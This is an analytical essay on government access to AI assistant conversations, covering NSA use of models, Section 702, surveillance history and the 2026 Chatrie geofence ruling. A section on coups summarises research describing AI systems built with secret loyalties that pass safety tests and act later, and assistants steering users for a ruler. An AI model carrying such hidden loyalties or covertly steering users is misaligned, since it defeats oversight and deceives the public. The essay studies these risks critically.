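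Restore the Fourth's more original argument is that prompts to a language model would probably escape the rules for logging searches. When an agent looks up an American by name or email address, the system logs the search and the reason for it, so that the intelligence court can audit them later. With a language model, an agent could instead ask for every message that is probably evidence of terrorism. The request would name nobody, but Americans would appear in the answer. The group wants Congress to treat each American's message that a model reads as a separate search.

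It does not show that the government would exempt prompts. It also goes too far in saying that both companies had agreed to let their models take in the whole database, since OpenAI's amended terms exclude the NSA for now. But the criticism of Anthropic is fair, because a company that objects to combining purchased records about Americans should explain why reading their intercepted messages is acceptable.

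Anthropic does not appear to have replied. Amodei's earlier statement supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" without mentioning the Americans whose messages the NSA collects during them. Those messages deserve attention, even though a defender could argue that purchases from data brokers are more worrying because nobody outside the agencies reviews them, while the intelligence court at least reviews the rules for Section 702. The question already has practical importance. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, weeks after its parent department had declared the company a security risk.

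### Section 702 expires and the collection continues

Congress had a chance to settle the matter in 2026, because Section 702 was due to expire in April. A bipartisan group of members insisted on a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages, and the House and Senate agreed only to short extensions. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed a ten-day extension as more time to fight for the warrant rule.

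In June, seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. A last attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties (Tucker, 2026, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*), and the law lapsed.

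This changed little in practice, because existing court orders let the NSA and other agencies go on collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). That probably explains why Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found legislators in no hurry a month later. In November, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden refused to support it without major reforms.

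As of 20 November, Congress had passed neither a lasting renewal nor a warrant rule, and the debate had produced no limit on searches by AI. A warrant rule written only for searches by name would not cover the kind of prompt that Restore the Fourth describes.

### The bill on data brokers

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would deal with purchases more directly. Its principle is that an agency should need a court's approval to buy data about Americans if it would need that approval to demand the same data from a company. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not, and it expired when that Congress ended.

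The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* treats the House vote as evidence that limits on government access to data can win bipartisan support. The vote is decent evidence of that, although a narrow majority in one chamber is not enough to make a law. The White House's recommendations for AI legislation, published in March 2026, would override state AI laws but do not mention the Fourth Amendment. That same month, the ACLU and CDT told the appeals court that no federal statute stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain.

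### What a contract clause can do

Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual, and they were of limited use because Anthropic could not tell whether the department broke them. It could not see the department's prompts. A monitoring tool in the government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either. Even asking questions was risky. In his memo, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, and he counted this as a sign of hostility. According to his later testimony, the incident was a remark by one executive to a military software supplier.

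OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation because it runs the service in its own cloud and uses its own classifiers to check that the department respects the limits. Its staff are also supposed to be involved. But the classifiers may be unable to distinguish coordinates that an agency bought from those it intercepted or collected from its own trucks. No one outside the company and the department can check the result under this arrangement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the new wording but said people should not "have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

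The two parties can also change the terms at any time by agreement. OpenAI and the department strengthened theirs within a few days and could weaken them just as quickly. The NSA would need only a new agreement to gain access. The people in the database have no say in these changes because they are not parties to the contract, and most would never learn that it had changed.

Above all, a contract clause binds only one supplier. The department lost access to Claude and reached an agreement with OpenAI on the same day. If every large American company refused, an agency could still run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no vendor could see its work. Such a model might be somewhat worse, but researchers had already used one, Llama 3.3, to profile people from their ChatGPT histories.

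Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the purchases, and the criticism that followed led OpenAI and the department to address purchased data in their agreement. A company can make this kind of surveillance slower and more embarrassing for a government that wants it, but only a law could forbid it no matter which model the government used, and Congress had not passed one.

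## Surveillance and concentrated power: theory and evidence

Plenty of governments have spied on their citizens and lost power anyway, so access to everyone's conversations does not guarantee lasting control. The argument that it might do so now goes roughly like this:

1. Rulers who want to stay in power need to know who opposes them.
2. Finding out used to take a great many people, all of whom had to be willing to do the work.
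3. Language models can do most of the watching, so a small group no longer needs those people.
4. Citizens who know the state is watching are too frightened to organise, so no opposition grows large enough to remove the group.

There is good evidence that surveillance used to need a lot of staff, and some evidence that software reduces the number needed. The claim about fear is less well supported. It also conflicts with the rest of the argument, because people have to know about surveillance to fear it, and once they know, they stop saying what the ruler wants to find out.

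### The Stasi's 280,000 helpers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. It opened letters, listened to phone calls and secretly broke into flats. According to BStU, the archive that holds its files, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. In a country of about 16 million people, that comes to:

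- 91,015 + 189,000 = 280,015 people working for the Stasi
- 16,000,000 ÷ 280,015 ≈ 57 residents for each of them

Estimates of the number of Stasi informers vary. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the previous figure for 1989 as 174,000. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives 142,000 informers and 85,000 regular staff for the 1980s. Even with this lower estimate of informers, the Stasi had one informer or staff member for every 70 residents.

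Most Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs. An officer chose each informer, generally turning away volunteers, and met them regularly in secret to hear about their friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi very rarely forced anyone to inform. Some informers believed in socialism, and others wanted help with their careers. The Stasi therefore had to find and manage a huge number of people, any of whom could lie or lose interest.

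At the same ratio, a country of 100 million would need 1.75 million people. By contrast, a government could process the conversations of 16 million people for about $7.8 million, using the earlier estimate of 49 cents a person for summarising a million tokens of chat. This comparison makes the software look more capable than it is, because an informer could hear what someone said in a bar and go back to ask more, while a model can only read what people have typed. But most of the people who worked for the Stasi listened and reported, and a language model can take over that work.

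Software can also make searches easier to combine. *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* gives an example in which a location search places someone at a scene, camera footage shows her route and something she was carrying, and an image search finds other people who handled the object. A detective might do this for one murder, but an agency with enough computing power could try it for everyone at a demonstration, and would make errors in the process.

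### What informers did to trust

People who want to organise against a government have to trust each other. Lichter and colleagues measured how the Stasi's informers affected trust after the Stasi was gone. The East German government made almost all decisions centrally, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. Lichter and colleagues compared people who had lived in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, where life was otherwise fairly similar, and followed them through surveys after reunification.

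The average East German county had 0.38 active Stasi informers per 100 residents. An extra 0.14 informers per 100 residents lowered people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation and their monthly income by €84. It also made them less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. The effect on trust is small, but the surveys measured it in 2003 and 2008, well over a decade after the Stasi closed.

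Surveillance through assistants might not do the same damage. East Germans distrusted their friends because a friend could be an informer. Someone who distrusts her assistant can stop using it and still talk to her sister. But her sister might paste the conversation into an assistant to ask for advice, and unintentionally reveal it to the state.

### The dictator's dilemma

In late 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania, spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. Video shows his shock when the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses him to illustrate a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe had identified. Dictators have enormous power over their people but cannot know whether the people genuinely support them (Wintrobe, 2012, *The Dictator's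 Dilemma*), because people tell a ruler less the more he frightens them.

Gehlbach and colleagues turn this into a model. A popular ruler always gets applause. An unpopular one gets it with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular before anyone claps. After the applause, the chance that he is popular is:

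- 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × q)

In a mild regime where q is 0.1, this is about 81%. In a harsh one where q is 0.9, it is about 32%, so he has learned almost nothing from the applause. He can call out the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or he can do nothing and risk being overthrown like Ceauşescu.

In the model, only a moderately repressive ruler can lose power, because he sometimes takes the chance that his public support is sincere. A very repressive ruler already has his forces in place, so he can easily call them out whenever he doubts that support. Wintrobe, by contrast, thought that not knowing their true support made powerful dictators less secure.

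The model also assumes that the ruler and the opposition hear the same applause. Secret access to private chats would break that assumption. The ruler would learn that many people were unhappy, while each of them might still think that few others were. He could then save his forces for real threats. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that reading assistant conversations could help an autocrat more than a larger police force.

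Surveillance through AI assistants works only while people keep confiding in them, which gives the ruler a reason to hide it, but hidden surveillance does not frighten anyone. Rulers have found other ways to learn what people think. Gehlbach and colleagues show that partly competitive elections can help, and *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) examines the institutions that communist governments in Europe and China built to gather information, including some meant to detect discontent before people expressed it openly.

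### Whether people stop asking

The best evidence on how people react to learning about surveillance comes from the months after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then fell suddenly by between 20% and 30%, depending on the method, and continued to decline.

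Interest in terrorism was probably fading in the months after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which may explain part of that drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker partly addressed this problem in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* with Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the American government. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few per cent relative to the others.

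These studies suggest that people keep using a service they think the government can see, but avoid certain subjects. This limits what a ruler can learn, because a critic may keep asking for recipes but stop mentioning protests, the subject most useful to the ruler. Her other chats may still reveal her age or religion, though in the tests on Indian users, ordinary chats were a poor guide to how people voted.

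There does not seem to be a comparable before-and-after study of AI assistants. Researchers could run a good one by comparing users' donated chat histories from before and after the publicity about police referrals that followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026. The closest evidence is the experiment in which people disclosed more intimate things to a chatbot when they felt anonymous. If that holds outside the laboratory, users would confide less as they learned that the police could identify them.

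### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether AI helps an autocratic government control its population. It combines 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. A year after buying it, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This supports the claim that software reduces the need for people, although the police still needed staff to interpret the results.

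It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest. Police bought more of it where there was more unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. They estimated how much unrest a prefecture's weather would normally produce when there was unrest elsewhere in China, then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

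A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by at least half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments.

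The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. It passes only a loose test of statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, though the result is stronger with more controls. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Facial recognition identifies people who are already in the street. Access to chats might reveal a protest while people were still planning it, but nobody has measured that effect.

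Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) suggests that surveillance also changes how a government treats people who never protest. A ruler who cannot identify opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, while one who can identify them can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Using data from Chinese counties, Xu found that digital surveillance led to more arrests of activists and less spending on public goods. People can therefore lose some influence over their government even if the police take no interest in them.

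The same purchases helped the companies that sold the technology. In Beraja and colleagues' data, firms produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, within two years of winning a first contract that followed local unrest. They also became more likely to export, which could make similar tools easier for other governments to buy.

### How a score can turn people against each other

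In *Digital Dystopia* (2021), the economist Tirole models a state that gets citizens to enforce conformity on each other, instead of relying only on fear of the police. Each citizen decides whether to treat others decently and whether to obey the government on political matters. Her neighbours and business partners want to know if she is decent, but they don't much care about her politics. If the state published the two facts separately, she could dissent without losing her reputation for decency.

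So the state publishes a single score, and she gets a good one only if she is both decent and obedient. Let R be the value of a good score to her, C the cost of behaving decently and D her dislike of obeying. She will do both if:

- R − C ≥ D

Suppose one person's R is 10, C is 4 and D is 5. With separate scores she would behave decently, because 10 is more than 4, and refuse to obey, because obeying would leave her 5 worse off with no reward. With a single score she obeys, because 10 − 4 is more than 5. Someone whose D is 7 refuses. He then gets a bad score however decently he behaves, so he also has less reason to be decent. In the model, the state gains obedience by making people behave worse towards each other.

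The state can go further and lower the score of anyone who associates with a dissenter. Citizens with good scores then drop their dissenting friends, and others obey to avoid losing their friends. A woman with twenty friends, one of them a dissenter, has to give up only that friendship to protect her score. If ten are dissenters, she has to give up half her friends, and she may decide that the score isn't worth it. Tirole finds that the method works best on a population that was already fairly docile. East Germany used a cruder version, in which relatives of dissidents regularly got into trouble too.

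Assistant records would be useful for scoring citizens because users describe people who have never used the assistant. A message such as "My brother wants me to come on Saturday" reveals that the user has a brother and, in context, the brother's political opinion. The brother could lose points for a conversation he took no part in.

Tirole's scheme has demanding conditions. It largely fails among close friends and relatives, who know each other too well to need a score. The state also has to prevent others from publishing a score that leaves out politics. And it has to explain how its score works and stick to the rules, because people would learn to ignore the score if officials marked down anyone they disliked. This openness makes the scheme almost the opposite of secretly reading chats. Tirole calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not claim that governments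 have widely achieved this kind of control.

### An assistant that steers

An AI assistant writes half of the conversation, so whoever controls it can influence the user as well as learn about her, whereas a telephone company could record her calls but not take part in them. The assistant might leave out the time of a demonstration or exaggerate the penalty for attending. It might also recommend only state news agencies, as GigaChat began to do in 2025.

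Steering could ease the dictator's dilemma. A woman who stays at home because her assistant gave her a discouraging answer doesn't know she was steered, so she keeps confiding in the assistant. The operator can then read her later chats to see whether the answer worked, which a propaganda broadcaster could not do as easily.

It is less clear that detailed personal records make an assistant much more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where one side did better. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that personalisation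 added little compared with how developers trained and prompted the model. Both experiments tested open argument on political questions. An assistant could also influence people by quietly leaving things out over many months, which is much harder to study and may matter more.

Companies could exploit this position too. Tirole applies his model to a private platform that chooses which facts about politicians to reveal, and so wins favours from officials seeking re-election. An AI company that held a minister's private chats would have even better material for winning such favours. There is no evidence that any company has tried this, but members of Congress once worried about the FBI's files for the same reason.

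### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Two influential arguments from 2025 treat AI as a danger to democratic control for reasons that go well beyond surveillance. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and enough refusals can stop a coup. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

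- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could build systems with secret loyalties that pass safety tests and act later.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

None of these requires anyone to read the public's conversations. Surveillance would help the plotters find officers who might resist, but it would probably matter more after the coup, when they had to keep power. A government could also reduce the risk of a coup by banning secret loyalties, even if it did nothing about access to chat logs.

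The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, depends even less on surveillance. The paper argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, institutions could slowly stop responding to human interests without a plot or a dictator. Better surveillance would make it easier to ignore or suppress people who objected, but the process could happen even in a country with excellent privacy laws.

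However, both arguments make the Stasi comparison look more worrying. A ruler who automates only the informers still depends on people to carry out arrests. If he can automate the arrests too, he may not need to know much about his opponents' private thoughts.

### Knowledge without force

The East German government fell despite its informers. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces that had gathered there did not stop them. Two months later, citizens in Erfurt were the first to occupy a Stasi office. The Stasi had files on many of the people involved, but the files were not much use once the crowd was that large and nobody was willing to shoot.

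Repression is also expensive when it extends beyond a small minority, which is one reason Tirole expects some autocrats to prefer scoring citizens to imprisoning them. Better information can lower the cost by helping the police arrest a few organisers early. Such targeted arrests fit Xu's findings and are a more plausible danger than a state that punishes everyone who complains to a chatbot.

Noisy data causes a different problem for the ruler. Even if an autocrat doesn't care about punishing innocent people, doing so weakens the incentive to obey. Suppose software flags 90% of opponents and 5% of loyal citizens for arrest. Giving up opposition then reduces a person's risk of arrest from 90% to 5%. If the software flags 60% of loyal citizens, giving up opposition only reduces the risk to 60%, and some people may decide that they might as well protest. Role play, shared accounts and sarcasm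 would make a system based on chats flag more loyal citizens by mistake. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, so this objection is likely to weaken.

The ruler also has to trust the people who run the system. Autocrats face threats from colleagues as well as from the public, and an agency that can read everyone's messages can also read the cabinet's. By some accounts, East Germany's ruling Politburo had no real control over the Stasi from the mid-1950s onwards. In a democracy, courts, legislators and companies can also resist. Google turned away thousands of geofence warrants, and the Senate exposed the FBI's political work, though only decades after the abuse began. A government determined to keep power would presumably try to weaken these checks first.

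Finally, much of this access serves an ordinary public purpose. Police in Denver used search records to find the people who had set a fire that killed a family. Neither that ability nor a few dozen warrants for the chats of named suspects gives anyone permanent political control. But stored conversations that could help solve a murder this year could also help identify the organisers of a protest after the next election. The danger depends less on what the records contain than on whether a judge or a company can still refuse access to them.

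## The 2026 geofence ruling and proposed legal limits

The US Constitution lets a judge refuse the police access to a company's records only if obtaining them counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court settled whether obtaining phone location records is a search. It left the question open for conversations with AI assistants, although much of its reasoning seems to apply to them.

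### The robbery in Midlothian

On 20 May 2019 a man at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. He then drew a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed him walking over from a church next door before the robbery, apparently talking on a phone. The police still had no suspect by 14 June, when they obtained a geofence warrant covering a 150-metre radius around the building.

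Google first gave police an hour of location data for 19 unnamed users. It then supplied two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, for nine of them, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Later evidence included a confession and nearly $100,000 in cash, in bands signed by the teller.

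Officers first asked for further location data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. The narrower search still traced three of them to or from homes, a school or a hospital.

### Why six justices called it a search

The government argued that the police had never needed a warrant. On 29 June 2026 the Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, held that people can reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location records, so the police conduct a search when they obtain those records.

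Kagan relied on *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone-company records, and found Google's data more revealing. Google's data located a phone to within about 20 metres, while the records in *Carpenter* located it to an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Google also logged a position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and its data could suggest which floor of a building someone was on. Kagan considered the record a personal journal because people also used it themselves, for instance to remember a restaurant.

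The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveals very little. Kagan answered that even one visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that police can pick the two hours of a political rally out of a record that covers everything. A time limit restrains officers much less when they choose it afterwards. She also said that a small search is still a search, as when an officer opens the front door of a house a crack and sees only the rug.

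The government argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had switched the feature on. Kagan pointed out that Google kept prompting people to do so and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Her more general answer, which matters most for AI, was that nearly everything on a smartphone requires such a choice, so people do not surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

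Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through property law. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Gorsuch therefore counted it among the personal "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects.

### The dissents

Justice Samuel Alito thought the Court should not have taken the case because Google could no longer run such searches and Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway, since the police had relied on their warrant in good faith. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the ruling will probably not help Chatrie.

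On the merits, Alito compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's trips in return for its advice. He argued that for the first century of the country's history, nobody would have called a demand for those records a search. He added that even if Chatrie owned the files, Chatrie did not own the historical fact of where he had been. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's objection to deciding the case.

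Alito also asked why the Constitution should protect two hours of locations but not bank records, which can reveal someone's donations, doctors and religion. The majority has no very good answer, since it left *Miller*, the 1976 bank-records ruling, in place. Alito grouped Google searches and Venmo payments with the unprotected records, but predicted that the distinction would not last. Users of AI assistants could benefit if he is right.

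### Whether any geofence warrant can be valid

A search can still be lawful if a proper warrant authorises it, and the Court left the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had ruled against Chatrie, to decide whether this warrant was proper. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third stages were unlawful, because the warrant let officers choose whose movements and names to get without going back to a magistrate.

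The Fourth Circuit had scheduled argument in the case by 20 October, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad.

State courts were already disagreeing about this before *Chatrie*. In 2025, Georgia's highest court upheld a geofence warrant and found that its first two stages were not "general rummaging", according to the Congressional Research Service. In Texas that year, the nine judges of the top criminal court split three ways. Four assumed that the police needed a warrant and found theirs valid, two thought that no warrant was needed, and three saw protected privacy only in the last stage. *Chatrie* overrides the view that no warrant was needed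 but does not contradict the four who upheld the warrant, so police may go on seeking geofence warrants from the many other companies that log locations, such as Starbucks, an example given in the UNC School of Government's analysis.

### From locations to conversations

The holding in *Chatrie* concerns phone locations, and the Court reasoned in part that a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices whether or not the owner does anything. People choose to type prompts, so a prosecutor could argue that those who want privacy can do without AI chats, the same argument Pennsylvania's lead opinion made about Google searches. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether the ruling covers even keyword searches. The title of a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, suggests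 a broader reading, but the Court announced no rule for electronic records in general.

The email cases fill part of this gap. *Warshak* protects stored email in some federal courts. Kagan now lists emails, documents, photographs and calendars as things that users reasonably see as their own even when Google stores them. The remark is not binding, because nobody had asked the Court about email, but five justices signed it. A chat log is much more like the items Kagan lists than like the dialled numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. For example, the student who asked about her neck, her arrest and her visa put something like a letter and a photographed document into one conversation.

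*Chatrie* also weakens the objection that an assistant's provider, unlike an email company, uses the messages in its own business. Google also used location data in its business, including for advertising, but Chatrie kept his protection.

Gorsuch's approach may suit chats even better than location data. ChatGPT users can read, export and delete their conversations, and under OpenAI's terms they own what they type and what they get back. Alito's distinction between files and facts would not help the police much, since they would want the words themselves. Saved memories and safety scores are harder cases, because the company's software generates them and users cannot see all of them.

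The justices did not resolve exactly when the search takes place. The majority said police search when they acquire the records. Gorsuch thought the government had also searched Chatrie's data earlier, when it made Google look through the database. If he is right, carrying out one reverse prompt warrant could mean searching every account the provider holds. The Fifth Circuit and the Colorado Supreme Court had already disagreed over much the same point, and *Chatrie* did not settle their disagreement.

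### One exact prompt, or everyone who raised a topic

If courts require a warrant for chats, the warrant would need probable cause, which the Court describes as a "fair probability" that the records are where the police want to look and will help to catch or convict someone. It would also have to be particular enough that the search goes no further than its justification.

The Maine warrant meets both tests fairly easily because OpenAI probably held the quoted text under a single account, which was probably the suspect's.

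A demand for everyone who discussed a topic is much harder to justify. Go back to the window smashed at Saturday's protest, and suppose that 2,000 people in the city asked an assistant about the protest that week. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the culprit was one of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides would talk past each other:

- Chance that the list includes the culprit: 50%
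- Chance that any one person on it is the culprit: 0.5 ÷ 2,000 = 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000

The government would point to the 50%, because it argued in *Chatrie* that it needed probable cause only to believe that Google had information that would help solve the crime. A defence lawyer would point to the 1 in 4,000. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers, and the Supreme Court held that being in the tavern did not make someone a suspect. But officers with a valid warrant for a filing cabinet may glance at irrelevant papers to find the incriminating one, and Colorado's court saw keyword searches more in this way.

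*Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* urged the justices to think about such searches before they ruled. Its example for chatbots is a request for everyone who chatted about "lighting a building on fire" in a certain area and time. The professors list four features that make reverse searches dangerous:

- They give the police information about many people.
- They draw on huge stores of material that users created.
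- They mostly catch behaviour that is lawful and private.
- They group people by a superficial resemblance, such as a shared phrase, instead of a real connection.

The brief offers these features as a "field guide" to what police may try next, not as a legal test. Its other examples include hypothetical cases in which tax agents have a cloud company search every account for signs of a particular fraud, and FBI agents ask Dropbox for drafts of a whistleblower's letter to Congress. It also cites a real case in which two warrants for a newer kind of phone-company location record picked up 44,000 devices.

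Police have a serious interest in searching prompts, because someone who asks an assistant how to burn down a particular house may leave no other useful trace. Denver detectives solved a fatal arson by asking who had searched for the address. A request for users who asked about a particular address and method within a few days might match almost no innocent people, so it could be nearly as precise as a request for an exact prompt. But without a rough count of the matching accounts, a judge can hardly tell such a request from one that sweeps in thousands of people, and usually only the provider can produce that count.

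### Bans, caps and second warrants

The most detailed proposal is by the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, whose paper *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) argues that the Act probably does not authorise reverse searches at all. A Colorado trial court took a similar view in 2024 when it partly blocked a keyword warrant for violating the Act and placing an undue burden on Google.

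Ohm would add a section to the Act that bans reverse searches except the kinds Congress specifically permits, the first being geofence warrants. To get one, investigators would have to meet conditions borrowed from the Wiretap Act, showing that they are pursuing a serious crime and that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. The law would cap the number of people whose identities the police could learn, and a judge would supervise Google's three stages. That supervision would answer Jackson's objection that nobody outside the police and Google controlled the later stages of the Midlothian warrant.

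Applied to chats, the default ban would stop a search for everyone who had mentioned a protest. On its face, it would also stop the Maine warrant, which investigators used to look for an unknown person through his words but which probably exposed hardly anyone else. Congress could allow such warrants by adding a second exception for searches for exact text, capped at one or two accounts.

A cap on the number of people police may identify offers less protection when the records are conversations. With location data, Google could replace each name with a number and show the police a set of dots on a map. A chat without a name may still mention the user's employer, street and sister, and those details could identify the user, much as reporters identified Thelma Arnold from her numbered searches. Officers allowed to unmask only three people could still read 2,000 conversations. A better first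 stage for chats would be a count of matches, which the provider could give the judge without releasing any text.

New York legislators have proposed a blunter solution, a bill introduced for the 2025–26 session that would ban reverse location and keyword searches even with a warrant. The advantage of a ban is that it doesn't depend on judges being careful, and some have approved geofence warrants covering thousands of people. But such a ban would also have ruled out the search that solved the Denver arson. And because the bill deals with locations and search terms, a prosecutor could argue that it doesn't cover prompts to an assistant.

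Utah already generally requires a warrant for geofence data and separately restricts keyword warrants. Washington state's law instead limits private companies' ability to set up geofences around health-care facilities. State laws generally do not bind federal agents, but state and local police served most of the geofence warrants, so rules for them would matter a great deal.

One option the Congressional Research Service lists for Congress is to require police to get a second warrant before a company reveals anyone's identity. This would mean some extra time and paperwork for the police. Google reportedly handles about 400 keyword warrants a year, so the burden on the courts would be small.

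### Demands about ideas

A search for everyone who asked about abortion or a banned book also raises a free-speech problem, because it singles people out for what they were thinking about. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court said judges must apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude" when the police seek material that the First Amendment may protect. But it refused to create a separate test for such searches, and upheld the search of the student newspaper.

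Colorado's constitution offers more protection. In 2000, police found a drug laboratory in a trailer home, along with two books on making drugs and an empty envelope from the Tattered Cover, a Denver bookshop. They wanted to search the shop's records to find out which resident had bought the books. The Colorado Supreme Court blocked the search in 2002. It ruled that police must show a compelling need for a customer's records, and that the shop must have a hearing to object before any search. Judges must consider whether police have other ways to get the information, whether the request is too broad, and whether police want the records because of what the books say.

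That last factor separates the two kinds of chat search. The agents in Maine used the prompts and replies to identify a user, and any other unusual text would have worked as well, whereas a request for everyone who discussed a protest depends entirely on the subject. The Colorado test would not necessarily forbid such a request, since catching a murderer might be a compelling need, but finding out who broke a window probably would not be. The hearing is perhaps the more valuable part of the test, because it lets a provider object before the police have read anything.

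### A privilege for AI conversations

OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued for going further. In a podcast interview in July 2025, he said that people, especially young people, were using ChatGPT as a therapist and life coach, and that a court could make OpenAI produce those conversations in a lawsuit. He thought the conversations deserved the same kind of protection as a talk with a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Such a legal privilege generally keeps a conversation out of evidence even when it is relevant.

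In the best-known ruling so far, however, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held in February 2026 that prosecutors could use the businessman Bradley Heppner's Claude conversations, which the FBI had seized. Heppner had used Claude to work out a possible defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data to others, including the authorities. Heppner had also acted on his own initiative, so the documents did not count as his lawyers' preparation for trial. Rakoff suggested that he might have ruled differently if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

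The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in an employment case. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a person without a lawyer prepares for trial herself. But the odd result is that someone with a lawyer may get less protection for asking an assistant than someone without one.

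Rakoff also wrote that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to an AI platform. *Chatrie*, decided four months later, makes that remark harder to defend as a general statement. It does not undermine his ruling on privilege, because the government can need a warrant to get a document and still be free to use it at trial.

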